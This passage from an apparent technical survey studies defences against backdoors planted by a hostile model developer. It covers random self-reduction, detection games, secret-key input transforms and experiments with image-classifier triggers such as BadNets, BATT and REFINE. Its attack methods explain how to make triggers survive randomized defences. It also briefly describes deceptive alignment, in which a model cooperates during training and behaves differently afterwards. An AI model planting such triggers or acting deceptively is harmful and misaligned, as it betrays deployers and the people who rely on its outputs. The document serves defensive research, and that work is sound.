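Both points are then uniformly random over the region when considered separately, although together they always line up with $x^*$.

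The density used to pick $x'$ along the line matters because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is far from any given point. If $x^*$ is the centre of a ball and the deployer picks $x'$ uniformly along the line, $x'$ lands within half the radius of $x^*$ half the time. That inner ball contains only $2^{-n}$ of the volume, so the developer could corrupt all of it without measurably reducing the model's accuracy. Half of the deployer's pairs would then include a point that the model answers wrongly.

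If $r$ and $r'$ are the distances of the two points from $x^*$, the deployer extends the straight line through the two answers back to $x^*$:

$$y^* = (1-\lambda)f(x) + \lambda f(x'), \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{r-r'}.$$

It repeats this with many pairs, drops those with $|\lambda| > 4n$, and takes the median of the remaining results. The median is robust to wildly wrong answers on a minority of pairs. The number of queries does not depend on $n$, and the method needs no labelled examples, whereas fitting a new linear model needs a number proportional to $n$.

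The disadvantage is that small errors in the model's answers grow by a factor of order $n$. In a ball with 100 dimensions, half of all random points lie between 98.6 and 99.7 per cent of the way from the centre to the surface. Two such points are at most about 1 per cent of the radius apart. The deployer has to extend the line between them by roughly a hundred times that distance to reach the centre, and any error in its slope grows accordingly.

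The theorem allows for this by requiring the model to be within $\delta/(20n)$ of the right answer on 99 per cent of inputs for the final answer to be within $\delta$. A bank that uses 100 inputs ($n = 100$) and wants credit scores correct to 10 points would need a model correct to 0.005 points. The task itself must also be that close to linear. The developer fully controls where the final answer falls within the margin of $\delta$, so a model could still give favoured applicants a few extra points.

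An improved version uses some trusted examples to estimate and subtract the developer's systematic bias, assuming that the noise in the true labels is independent and outside the attacker's control. The answer is then right on average for every input, though the developer can still make it more variable. Ignoring constants, errors grow by a factor of $n^{0.9}$, which is about 63 instead of 100 for 100 inputs.

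For polynomials of degree $d$, the deployer draws $d+1$ points on the line, and errors grow by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$. With $n=100$ input variables and degree 2, this factor is 160,000 before constants. Much of this growth is unavoidable if the deployer must recover the true value at every input. For example, on a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the constant function 0 and $(1-\|x\|^2)^2$ differ by 1 at the centre, but by less than 0.0001 on all but a fraction of the ball smaller than $10^{-21}$. A model that always outputs 0 is therefore extremely accurate for both functions, and no number of queries to it can show which value is right at the centre.

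### Tasks without structure

For arbitrary tasks, mitigation with query access is no easier than learning the task again. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues derive this from a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman. Suppose a defence works for every distribution of inputs. A learner with no model could then collect a large enough set of labelled examples and treat it as the entire population. Whenever the defence queried the model, the learner could look up the answer in the set. The defence would produce an accurate model without using the delivered one, so access to the delivered model can't have made the task much easier.

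They also give an explicit example in which the right answer for each string of $n$ bits is an independent coin toss, so the answers to other strings carry no information about the answer to $x^*$. A defence that uses $k$ examples and $q$ queries can do no better than a learner with a number of examples proportional to $k+q$. Random queries help only when the right answers for different inputs are related in a way the deployer already knows.

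### What has to stay secret

These guarantees hold even if the developer and the accomplice know the full procedure when they choose the model and $x^*$ respectively. They must not know the random draws in advance. As with smoothing, a deployer that makes new draws for each question can publish the draws afterwards.

Reusing one draw is riskier. In the modular example, if the accomplice knows $r$ and an input $z$ on which the model gives a planted answer, the accomplice can submit $z-r$ to make the deployer ask the model about $z$. The draws also have to be hidden from any party that can compare queries. Each query alone looks random, but anyone who sees both $x+r$ and $r$ can subtract to recover $x$. A remote service that keeps a log can do this, but a fixed model cannot because it answers each query separately.

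With enough repetitions, however, the deployer can use one set of draws for every question and even make it public, provided the draws are made after the developer has fixed the model. Each repetition reduces the chance of a wrong majority on any given input. If that chance is small enough relative to the number of possible inputs, a single list of draws will probably work for all of them. For polynomials of degree 2 in 100 variables modulo 101, about 8,400 repetitions give a 99 per cent chance that the list works for every input. If it does, an accomplice who reads the list cannot choose an input that produces a wrong majority. This method takes about 25,000 calls for each question, compared with 153 for fresh secret draws.

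Cryptographers have proved a related result for hash functions, which turn data into short, random-looking strings. *Correcting Subverted Random Oracles* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2018) considers a hostile supplier who alters a hash function on a negligible fraction of inputs. For example, the supplier can pick a secret prefix $z$ and make the function return $w$ whenever the input is $z$ followed by $w$. If a computer stores only the hash of its administrator's password, anyone who knows $z$ and steals that hash can log in by typing $z$ followed by the hash, without knowing the password.

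In their solution, the user draws random strings $r_1,\dots,r_\ell$ after receiving the altered function $\tilde h$, and replaces it with

$$\tilde h_R(x) = \tilde h_0\!\left(\tilde h_1(x\oplus r_1)\oplus\cdots\oplus \tilde h_\ell(x\oplus r_\ell)\right).$$

The symbol $\oplus$ denotes bitwise XOR, and $\tilde h_0,\dots,\tilde h_\ell$ are versions of $\tilde h$ made by adding a different label to the input. According to the theorem, the new function is as good as a truly random one against an attacker who makes a limited number of queries, even if the attacker knows every $r_i$. An administrator could therefore draw the strings $r_i$ when installing the system and store them openly. The strings must be public because everyone who uses a hash function must compute the same one.

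A single shift would not be enough, because the supplier could plant a fixed output at a secret input $m$, wait for $r_1$ to become public and then submit $m\oplus r_1$. Two shifts would also fail, because the supplier could plant one trigger in the first half of the input and another in the second half, then choose each half to cancel the corresponding shift. Russell, Tang and colleagues (2024), in an expanded version under the same title, use more than $n+4$ shifts for inputs of $n$ bits, or at least 261 for a 256-bit input. In 2020, Bhattacharyya and colleagues had pointed out a gap in the original proof sketch, and the expanded version completes the proof.

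The guarantee applies as inputs grow longer and is weak at practical sizes. Even if the supplier altered each function on only one 256-bit input, the stated bound would guarantee nothing after about 4,000 queries, ignoring constants. The construction also can't be applied directly to a classifier. The user can replace a hash function with a different random-looking function because a hash function has no right answer for each input. A classifier does have right answers, so a bank that combined the decisions on 261 scrambled loan applications would get a meaningless result. The result does confirm that randomness can protect against a supplier without staying secret, as long as the supplier has to commit first.

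### Detection when the trigger is random

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* defines a game in which the attacker first chooses a function $f$, and a trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker next produces an altered function $f^*$ from the same known class, which must give a different answer from $f$ at $x^*$ and disagree with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and a random ordinary input or $f^*$ and the trigger, and must say which. The defender can read the function's full description but has no correctly labelled examples.

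Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the original and altered functions could swap roles, and the defender couldn't tell which was the original. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do let the attacker choose $x^*$. They avoid the problem instead by having nature set the task and by not asking the defender to recover the original function.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of success depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The best achievable probability of a correct verdict is

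$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. If the VC dimension is 1,000, the defender can reliably catch a backdoor that alters far fewer than one input in 1,000. To do so, it draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs and labels them with the suspect function. That is few enough for all the labels to agree with the original at least four times in five. The defender learns a new function from these labels and uses it to predict the answer at the suspect input. After many repetitions, it raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the suspect function. As in random self-reduction, the evidence about one input comes from answers at random inputs elsewhere.

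This procedure can take exponential time. An efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn the class, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, reverses the output at a single input, the trigger, and obfuscates the circuit. An efficient defender can then do almost no better than guess, even after reading the whole circuit. This limit is stronger than the one for tasks without structure, because there the defender could only query the model.

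Some classes of model allow a much faster defence than learning. For decision trees whose inputs are uniformly random bits, the defender only has to count how many bits the tree reads before it gives an output. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to be at the end of a long path, and ordinary inputs rarely follow long paths. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in 1,000 follows a path of more than 20 bits. This defence needs one evaluation of the tree and no secret randomness, but the defender must be able to see inside the model.

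Christiano, Hilton and colleagues developed the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate during training and behaves differently when it detects that training is over. They note that the analogy is flawed because nothing makes the trigger random in deceptive alignment. A deployer faces the same problem when an opponent picks the input.

### Whether natural language has enough structure

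All the reductions above depend on a known relation between correct answers, such as the fact that a polynomial restricted to a line is still a polynomial. The defences of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also assume that inputs are spread uniformly over their domain. Real loan applications are not spread this way. A random combination of income, age and address may describe nobody, and so have no correct decision for the model to have learned. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether broader families of tasks common in real data have suitable structure, and whether a deployer could do better by using the model's weights.

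In April 2026, Alam and Saalmann listed as an open question whether natural language is "randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way". A reduction for language models would have to turn one prompt into several, each distributed like an ordinary prompt regardless of the original, and then recover the original answer from the replies. This is possible for some narrow tasks. For example, a deployer who uses a language model for arithmetic modulo a prime can apply the polynomial method, although an ordinary program would do the arithmetic better. But for a question such as whether a contract is enforceable, there is no comparable rule for deriving the answer from verdicts on random contracts. Paraphrasing does not provide one, because every paraphrase is still about the same contract.

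## What an attacker can do who knows the method but not the key

Most tasks have no known self-reduction, so deployers usually have to rely on transforms without a proof, such as shifting an image or rewording a prompt. Whether such a transform stops a trigger depends on what the developer knew about the transform when building the model.

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers adopt this assumption, and *The Taboo Trap* (2018) and several other papers apply it to machine learning. For a random transform, this means assuming that the attacker knows everything except which transform was drawn, even the probability of each one. The assumption is realistic as well as cautious, because the number of ways to alter an image without ruining it is limited, and the developer can read the same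 papers as the deployer.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defence may keep a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract it. Fresh randomness for each query meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to a model's outputs does not, because an attacker can extract it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. They also see no justification for evaluating a defence against attackers who are unaware of it.

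### The game and the value of secrecy

Let $\tau(x)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger added, and let $s(\theta,\tau,k)$ be the attack success rate when the deployer has drawn key $k$. The developer chooses the trigger $\tau$ and the weights $\theta$, but the weights must have good clean accuracy because the deployer will reject a model that performs badly on transformed inputs. The deployer chooses the distribution of keys, which must leave the system useful.

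A developer who has never heard of the defence builds a trigger for the model without any transform. Call its average success $S_0$. A developer who knows the distribution can do better, and an accomplice who also learns the draw can fit the trigger to it:

$$S_1=\max_{\theta,\tau}\;\mathbb{E}_k\,[\,s(\theta,\tau,k)\,],\qquad S_2=\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_k\,[\,\max_{\tau} s(\theta,\tau,k)\,].$$

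The three values satisfy $S_0 \le S_1 \le S_2$. The deployer gains $S_2-S_1$ by keeping the key secret. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the deployer should not count on the gap between $S_0$ and $S_1$, because it comes from the developer not knowing the method.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) measures how much a defender gains by hiding only whether an image classifier was trained against adversarial examples. The attacker prepares images on a stand-in model and does better if both models or neither had this training. These are the target's error rates on ImageNet under one attack.

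| Stand-in model | Target without the training | Target with the training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the training | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| With the training | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The defender's best strategy is to use the untrained target about 21.5 per cent of the time, which holds the error rate to 36.07 per cent. Publishing those odds doesn't help the attacker, because they make the attacker's two options equally good. If the defender has to reveal which target it is using, it should always use the trained one, which gives an error rate of 36.41 per cent. Keeping the choice secret therefore lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. Across nine attacks and two sets of images, secrecy lowered it by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 cases and made no difference in the rest.

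An unexpected leak would do more harm. If the defender kept randomizing while the attacker learned every draw, the error rate would rise to 41.1 per cent. A deployer who relies on a secret may choose options that are safe only while the secret is kept.

Theorists have shown that randomizing can help in games like this one. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier does better. The paper's own randomized classifier was right on 55 per cent of CIFAR-10 images under an adaptive attack, compared with 42 per cent for standard adversarial training. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that when both sides can randomize, neither gains by moving second, so a defender loses nothing by publishing the probabilities it uses. Both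 papers assume that the defender chooses the classifier, but here the developer chooses it.

### A patch that moves

Suppose a deployer shifts each 32-by-32 image horizontally and vertically by random multiples of four pixels, wrapping pixels around the edges. There are 64 possible shifts. The developer has planted a behaviour that is triggered by a four-by-four patch, but only in the bottom right corner. An accomplice who puts the patch in that corner without knowing the shift succeeds 1 time in 64. An accomplice who knows the shift can place the patch so that it lands in the corner every time. Keeping the shift secret therefore seems to reduce the accomplice's success rate by 98 percentage points.

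Even with this model, the accomplice could place sixteen copies of the patch, which would cover a quarter of the image and succeed a quarter of the time, provided the extra copies do not disturb the detector. If the deployer keeps using the same key, the accomplice can also try the 64 positions in turn until one works. The position that works reveals the shift, so this key fails the second condition of Carlini and colleagues.

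A developer who expects the shifts can do much better by training the model to respond to the patch in any of the 64 positions. One small patch then works under every key, so $S_1$ is close to 100 per cent and secrecy gives almost no protection. The deployer cannot object to training on shifted images, because the model has to recognise them to stay useful and an honest developer would train on them too. Adding more positions would not help the deployer much, because most image networks apply the same small filters across the whole image and can learn to detect a patch anywhere about as easily as in one place.

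### Averaging over the transforms

Researchers who attack honest models had already found the same answer. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted images that would fool a classifier from many camera angles and in different light. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an altered image $x'$ that works on average over a distribution $T$ of transformations:

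$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big].$$

Here $y^*$ is the class the attacker wants, and the second term penalises visible changes. At each step, the attacker samples several transformations, calculates how small changes to the image would affect the classifier's output under each, and adjusts the image in the average direction.

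"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a test of the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen class for 96.4 per cent of the random versions of an altered photograph. The paper also describes a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface pattern, which the classifier called a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the image.

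In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the method to attack defences. Their attacker knows the model's weights and the distribution of the random choices, but not which choices will be drawn. The attacks reduced accuracy to 0 per cent for defences based on random cropping, random rescaling and random deletion of neurons. These were among nine defences from one 2018 conference. Seven of the nine had seemed strong because they denied attackers a usable gradient, the signal that shows which way to change the input. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly.

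An attacker can treat a fixed secret in the same way. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), the defender uses one fixed secret bit string, and the attacker knows everything else about the design. The attacker assigns probabilities to the possible strings, based on several guesses about how the defender generated the string, and optimises the attack over that distribution.

### Robustness against invariance

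A model is invariant to a set of transforms if none of them changes its answer. If it were invariant on every input, an attacker could ignore the transform, because an input that fooled the original model would also fool the defended one. But if it is far from invariant, it answers many ordinary inputs wrongly after the transform. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that this conflict undermines random input transforms in general.

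The proof covers a simple task in which each input is a single number. Inputs from one class follow a bell curve of width 1 centred on $1$, and inputs from the other follow the same curve centred on $-1$. The best classifier uses only the input's sign. An attacker can move an input by up to 1. The defence adds to each input a random number drawn from a bell curve of width 1 centred on $1$. Robust accuracy here is the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The last column, which follows from the paper's formulas, gives the share of all inputs that are classified correctly under attack.

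| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Right under attack, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random number added, same classifier | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Threshold refitted to the new inputs | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Refitted, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

One line of their appendix puts the second robust accuracy at 67.7 per cent, but their formula gives 70.4.

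Adding the random number raises robust accuracy and lowers ordinary accuracy. Refitting the threshold recovers some of the ordinary accuracy but loses some of the robustness. Voting over many draws cancels the randomness and restores the original classifier. In this setting, the robustness provided by the defence provably falls strictly as invariance rises.

The last column never changes, so the defence does not increase the number of inputs the classifier gets right under attack. Robust accuracy rises only because the classifier gets fewer inputs right without an attack. Keeping the draw secret does not help here either, because the attacker's best move is always to push the input by 1 towards the other class.

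Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in real classifiers. They added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images and ran the same attack before and after fine-tuning the model on noisy images.

| Noise width | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
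| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

With the stronger noise, the original model resisted the attack mostly because its accuracy was near the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. The fine-tuned models kept some resistance, but their accuracy fell as the noise grew. BaRT, a defence that applies several random transforms in a random order, did worse. With up to six transforms on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, fine-tuning raised accuracy above 90 per cent and attack success to nearly 100 per cent.

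Many published defences also used too little randomness to require a special attack. Gao and colleagues repeated five successful attacks from earlier papers, but without averaging over random draws at each step. Against random cropping, the original attack had computed 30,000 gradients per image, while theirs succeeded 99 per cent of the time with 1,000. Against random rescaling, 200 gradients were enough for complete success. The other three attacks succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time. An ordinary attack takes many small steps, each with a new draw, so it averages over the draws anyway. Explicit averaging helped only when the randomness was strong. With noise of width 0.5 on ImageNet, it raised success from 34.8 to 40.3 per cent for the same number of gradients.

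### Whether this carries over to a hostile developer

All these attacks use adversarial examples, which the attacker makes after the defender has trained and deployed an honest model. A hostile developer has to fix the weights before the defender applies the transform, so if it didn't foresee the type of transform, it can't repair the trigger without sending an update. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* likens checking inputs at run time to giving the defender one more chance to modify the model after the attacker has.

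On the other hand, the developer shapes the model. Someone who makes an adversarial example has to find a weakness that survives the transforms, while the developer can create one by training the model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{k,x}\big[\,L(f_\theta(I_k(x)),\,y)+L(f_\theta(I_k(\tau(x))),\,y^*)\,\big],$$

where $L$ measures error, $y$ is the right answer and $y^*$ is the planted one. In practice, the developer draws a new key for each training image. An honest developer whose customer planned to transform inputs would minimise the first term too, and the second term plants the trigger.

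Adversarial attackers need to know how a small change to the input affects the answer, and a transform with sudden jumps obscures this. The developer does not need this information, because it adjusts only the weights and applies the transform to each image before passing it to the model. It can therefore train against any input transform it can run, however irregular.

The argument about invariance carries over only in part, because a deployer needs the model to be invariant on ordinary inputs but not on triggered ones. The first model in the patch example could recognise shifted images and still respond to the patch only in one corner. A model can therefore be useful even if its trigger does not survive the transform. But because the model must handle transformed ordinary inputs, the developer has an innocent reason to train on transformed images, and can use that training to make the trigger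 survive. Gao and colleagues advise defenders to look for randomness that disturbs only adversarial inputs, but a hostile developer decides during training which inputs the transform disturbs.

There is still a limit on what any developer can achieve. If the deployer transforms only the input, every model $f$ satisfies

$$\Pr_k[f(I_k(\tau(x)))=y^*]\;\le\;\Pr_k[f(I_k(x))=y^*]+\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the transformed versions of $x$ with and without the trigger. It measures how well an ideal observer who knows the menu but not the draw could tell them apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the noise is much larger than the trigger, $\Delta$ is small, which is why the first half of the smoothing theorem holds for every developer. In the patch example, the deployer's key changes the patch's position but leaves it visible, so $\Delta$ is 1 if the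 patch never occurs in ordinary images.

### What the argument leaves open

One way to hide a trigger is to scramble the input thoroughly, but this also makes ordinary inputs unusable to the delivered model, so the deployer has to do some training with the key. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, divided images into small blocks, scrambled or encrypted the pixels within each block, and trained a whole classifier on the result. The best version classified 92.30 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.45 per cent for an ordinary classifier. Under an attack that used the right algorithm with the wrong key, its accuracy was 91.48 per cent. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that a keyed preprocessing step modelled on the AES cipher greatly reduced how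 often an attack on a model trained with one key worked on a model trained with another, and that the Gmail classifier now includes this step.

In both cases, the defender trained the whole classifier. It would take less compute to keep the delivered model and train a small adapter that converts scrambled inputs into a form the model can use. But if the adapter reverses the scrambling, it will restore the trigger along with the rest of the image. The defence works only if the adapter preserves what the task needs without restoring the trigger.

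A deployer could also use transforms too varied for the developer to train against. The difficulty for the developer depends on how many different detectors they would have to fit into the model without harming its accuracy. The number of keys is a poor guide to this difficulty, because one detector can cover all 64 shifts and would cover a million. Gao and colleagues suggest splitting a task into independent parts, such as the frequency bands of a recording, when each part is enough to give the answer. If the deployer picks a part at random, the attack has to work on all of them. A hostile developer could plant a trigger in every part, but the accomplice would then have to alter every part of the input.

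Tests can easily overstate the protection that variety gives. Researchers took three years to break the full version of BaRT, which draws on 25 kinds of transform. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which randomizes a classifier's scores, widening the random range made an averaging attack less successful because the attacker needed more queries to estimate the true scores. This helps against an outsider who pays for each query, but the developer can run the model and the defence on its own machines as often as it likes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an attack that reduced the robustness of most deterministic defences to nearly zero but did much less damage to randomized ones. The paper attributes much of the difference to the difficulty of optimising against randomness, and says the randomized defences' true robustness is probably low.

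Self-reductions hide a trigger completely, since $\Delta$ is 0 for each query taken alone.

Recent theory also suggests that a fixed key is safe for only a limited number of queries. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026) studies sketches, short random summaries from which a program estimates a property of a long list of numbers. A program that uses a fresh copy for each query can safely answer about as many adaptive queries as it has copies. If it reuses its randomness but limits what each answer reveals, the number grows with the square of the sketch's size. The paper's attacks show that linear sketches cannot exceed this quadratic limit. No one has proved a comparable limit for transforms of neural networks, but a deployer with a fixed key should expect one and replace the key before reaching it.

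For some tasks, a secret key does not help the defender. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves that every classification task allows at least one of a planted behaviour that the recipient cannot remove, a defence against adversarial inputs, or a "transferable attack", which is a set of queries that look like ordinary data but fool every defender with a given amount of computing power. The paper constructs a task with such an attack from fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The attack also works against a defender with a secret key, because that defender is a random mixture of defenders with fixed keys, and the attack fools each of them. Where a defence does exist, the paper's rule of thumb is that the square of the attacker's computation is enough to build it. Against an attacker who uses $10^{20}$ operations,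 that would be $10^{40}$, far more than training a trustworthy model from scratch would take.

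## Experiments on image classifiers

Random transforms are simplest to test on image classifiers, because the trigger is often a small patch that the deployer can move with almost no computation. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker expected the patch to move.

### Moving a fixed patch

In BadNets, a standard attack, the attacker stamps a small patch on some of the training images and gives them all the same false label. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, did this with a 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner of CIFAR-10 images. The trained model gave the attacker's label to every stamped test image when the square was in its original position, but to fewer than half when the team moved it by two or three pixels.

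They built two defences that exploit this weakness. Flip mirrors each image left to right. ShrinkPad shrinks the image by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. Neither needs training data, access to the weights or noticeable computing time. Flip has no key, and ShrinkPad's key is only the position of the smaller image. Shrinking a 32-by-32 image by four pixels leaves 25 possible positions, so the key holds less than five bits.

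The table gives attack success rates on ResNet-34, a common image network. The blended attack uses a faint version of the same square. The label-consistent attack stamps only images that already show the target class, so their labels look right to anyone inspecting the data.

| Attack | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
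| Blended | 100% | 0.8% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Label-consistent | 98.7% | 98.8% | 24.2% | 4.8% |

Flip fails against the label-consistent attack because that trigger looks the same when mirrored. Shrinking the image by two pixels leaves only nine possible positions, one of which keeps the square close to its original corner. This probably explains part of the attack's remaining success. An accomplice who can submit the same image repeatedly would need about seven attempts to trigger the BadNets backdoor.

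Flip reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the four-pixel ShrinkPad reduced it by about three. The loss in accuracy depends on the task, however, because flipping an image of a deer leaves its label correct, while flipping a "turn left" sign changes its meaning to "turn right".

Changing pixel values without moving the pixels hardly helped. Gaussian noise of width 20, on a scale up to 255, cut clean accuracy from 94.1 to 36.4 per cent and left the BadNets attack's success rate at 100 per cent. The BadNets square is much larger than that noise, so the smoothing theorem offers no useful protection against it. Under random changes to hue, contrast, brightness and saturation, all three attacks still succeeded at least 92 per cent of the time.

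### Training the patch to survive

Li and colleagues planted the same triggers again, but during training they randomly flipped the poisoned images and shrank them by up to four pixels. On ResNet-34, all three attacks now succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time against every defence in the table, and BadNets succeeded every time.

In this test they also transformed the clean training images. Otherwise the model might have learned to treat ShrinkPad's black border as a trigger, and the border, not the square, would have caused the high success rates.

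Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) note in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that a backdoor that survives the deployer's transforms is easy to design once the attacker knows which transforms the deployer uses. They expect that attackers usually won't know this, and suggest that attackers train the backdoor on a set of common transforms instead.

A deployer can still weaken the attack by using transforms outside the range covered in training. Attack success fell sharply when the deployer shrank the images by more than four pixels. But stronger shrinkage also makes ordinary images harder to recognise, and the developer can train for a wider range. Training for a wider range did not weaken BadNets or the blended attack against the four-pixel ShrinkPad. It did weaken the label-consistent attack, which had too few poisoned images to cover the extra variation, but a developer who controls the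 whole training run can add as many poisoned images as it likes.

The same training made the trigger work in photographs of printed images. The team printed images stamped with the trigger and photographed them from different distances. The model trained on transformed images gave every photograph the attacker's label, while the ordinary BadNets model classified them correctly.

### When the transform is the trigger

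A developer can also plant a behaviour that responds to a transform. *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack triggered by rotating the whole image by 16 degrees or shifting it six pixels to the right. This leaves no patch for a defence to move or erase, and a slightly tilted photograph does not look suspicious.

To plant the rotation trigger, the attacker rotates 5 per cent of the training images by 16 degrees and gives them the target label. The remaining images are rotated by random angles of up to 10 degrees either way and keep their correct labels, which teaches the model to treat only the chosen angle as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time, and the model's accuracy on clean images was 90.4 per cent, compared with 92.3 per cent for a clean model. The trigger succeeded less at other angles, although angles close to 16 degrees often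 worked. In a test with real traffic signs, photographing a sign at the right angle set off the planted behaviour.

ShrinkPad leaves a tilted image tilted, so it should not stop this trigger, a 16-degree rotation. Flip would reverse the tilt, which might work unless the developer had trained the model to respond to tilts in both directions. A deployer who rotated images at random over a wide range would sometimes rotate an ordinary image by 16 degrees and set off the behaviour, even though nobody had tried to trigger it.

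*REFINE* compares several defences against the same attacks, using a smaller network, ResNet-18. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success on CIFAR-10. The blended trigger here is a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image, and WaNet is an attack that slightly warps the image. The last column is the paper's own defence, also called REFINE.

| Attack | No defence | ShrinkPad | REFINE |
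|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.2% / 100% | 84.5% / 13.4% | 90.4% / 0.8% |
| Blended | 91.0% / 100% | 84.0% / 5.9% | 89.9% / 1.7% |
| WaNet | 91.2% / 100% | 84.5% / 34.8% | 90.3% / 1.0% |
| Patch trained on transformed images | 93.8% / 100% | 90.1% / 13.7% | 90.8% / 1.7% |
| BATT | 92.5% / 100% | 86.1% / 100% | 90.5% / 1.2% |

ShrinkPad had no effect on BATT and lowered accuracy by more than six percentage points. Two newer defences, which rebuild each image with a generative network, also left BATT with a success rate of at least 98 per cent.

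The patch trained on transformed images is Li and colleagues' attack, which beat ShrinkPad in their own tests. Its low success rate here fits their finding that the attack fails when the deployer shrinks images more than they were shrunk in training. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the same attack still succeeded 56.7 per cent of the time. ShrinkPad lowered this model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 3.7 points, about half the drop for most of the other models, presumably because this one had already learned to recognise shrunken images.

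### How far the features have to move

*REFINE* offers a theorem to explain why mild transforms fail. Let $f(x)$ be the internal scores that a model with $K$ classes computes for an input $x$, and let $F(x)$ be the probabilities it derives from them. If the defence turns $x$ into $\tilde x$, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|F(x)-F(\tilde x)\|_2 \;\le\; 2\alpha\sqrt{K}\;W_1(\mu,\tilde\mu).$$

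Here $\mu$ and $\tilde\mu$ are the distributions of the scores before and after the transform, and $W_1$ measures how far the first distribution must be moved to turn it into the second. The factor $\alpha$ measures how strongly the transformed input depends on the original, and equals 1 when they are independent. The paper applies this to triggered inputs. A transform that keeps the model useful tends to preserve the model's internal features, and therefore its predictions on triggered inputs.

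The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the defence replaces every image with another drawn at random from the same collection. The overall distribution of scores does not change, so $W_1$ is 0 and the theorem implies that no prediction changes, but most do. The proof wrongly treats two class indices as fixed when they depend on both images.

A simpler bound is true and supports the same argument:

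$$\mathbb{E}\,\|F(x)-F(\tilde x)\|_2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(\tilde x)\|_2.$$

The bound compares each input with its own transformed version, not whole distributions. It holds because converting scores to probabilities never increases the distance between two inputs. The deployer therefore has to change a triggered image's scores to change the model's answer, but this doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since the new scores may still favour the attacker's label or another wrong one.

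### Shuffling the labels

Of the defences tested on planted behaviour in image classifiers, REFINE is the closest to a keyed transform. Most defences keep the meaning of the model's outputs fixed, which limits how far they can move the features of ordinary images. REFINE removes this limit by changing what the outputs mean.

1. It draws a random relabelling of the classes in which no class keeps its own name. For example, the model's answer "airplane" might now mean "cat", and its answer "cat" might mean "ship".
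2. It trains an input network, which turns each image into another image of the same size. The training rewards the network when the model's answer to the new image, after relabelling, matches the model's own answer to the original. A cat therefore has to become something that the model calls an airplane.
3. For each query, it runs the image through the input network, then through the unchanged model, and translates the answer.

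In the notation used earlier, the relabelling is both the key $k$ and the output map $O_k$, and the trained network is the input map $I_k$. The deployer needs no correct labels because the delivered model supplies them. A second term in the training loss pulls transformed images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The transformed images contain nothing a person can recognise.

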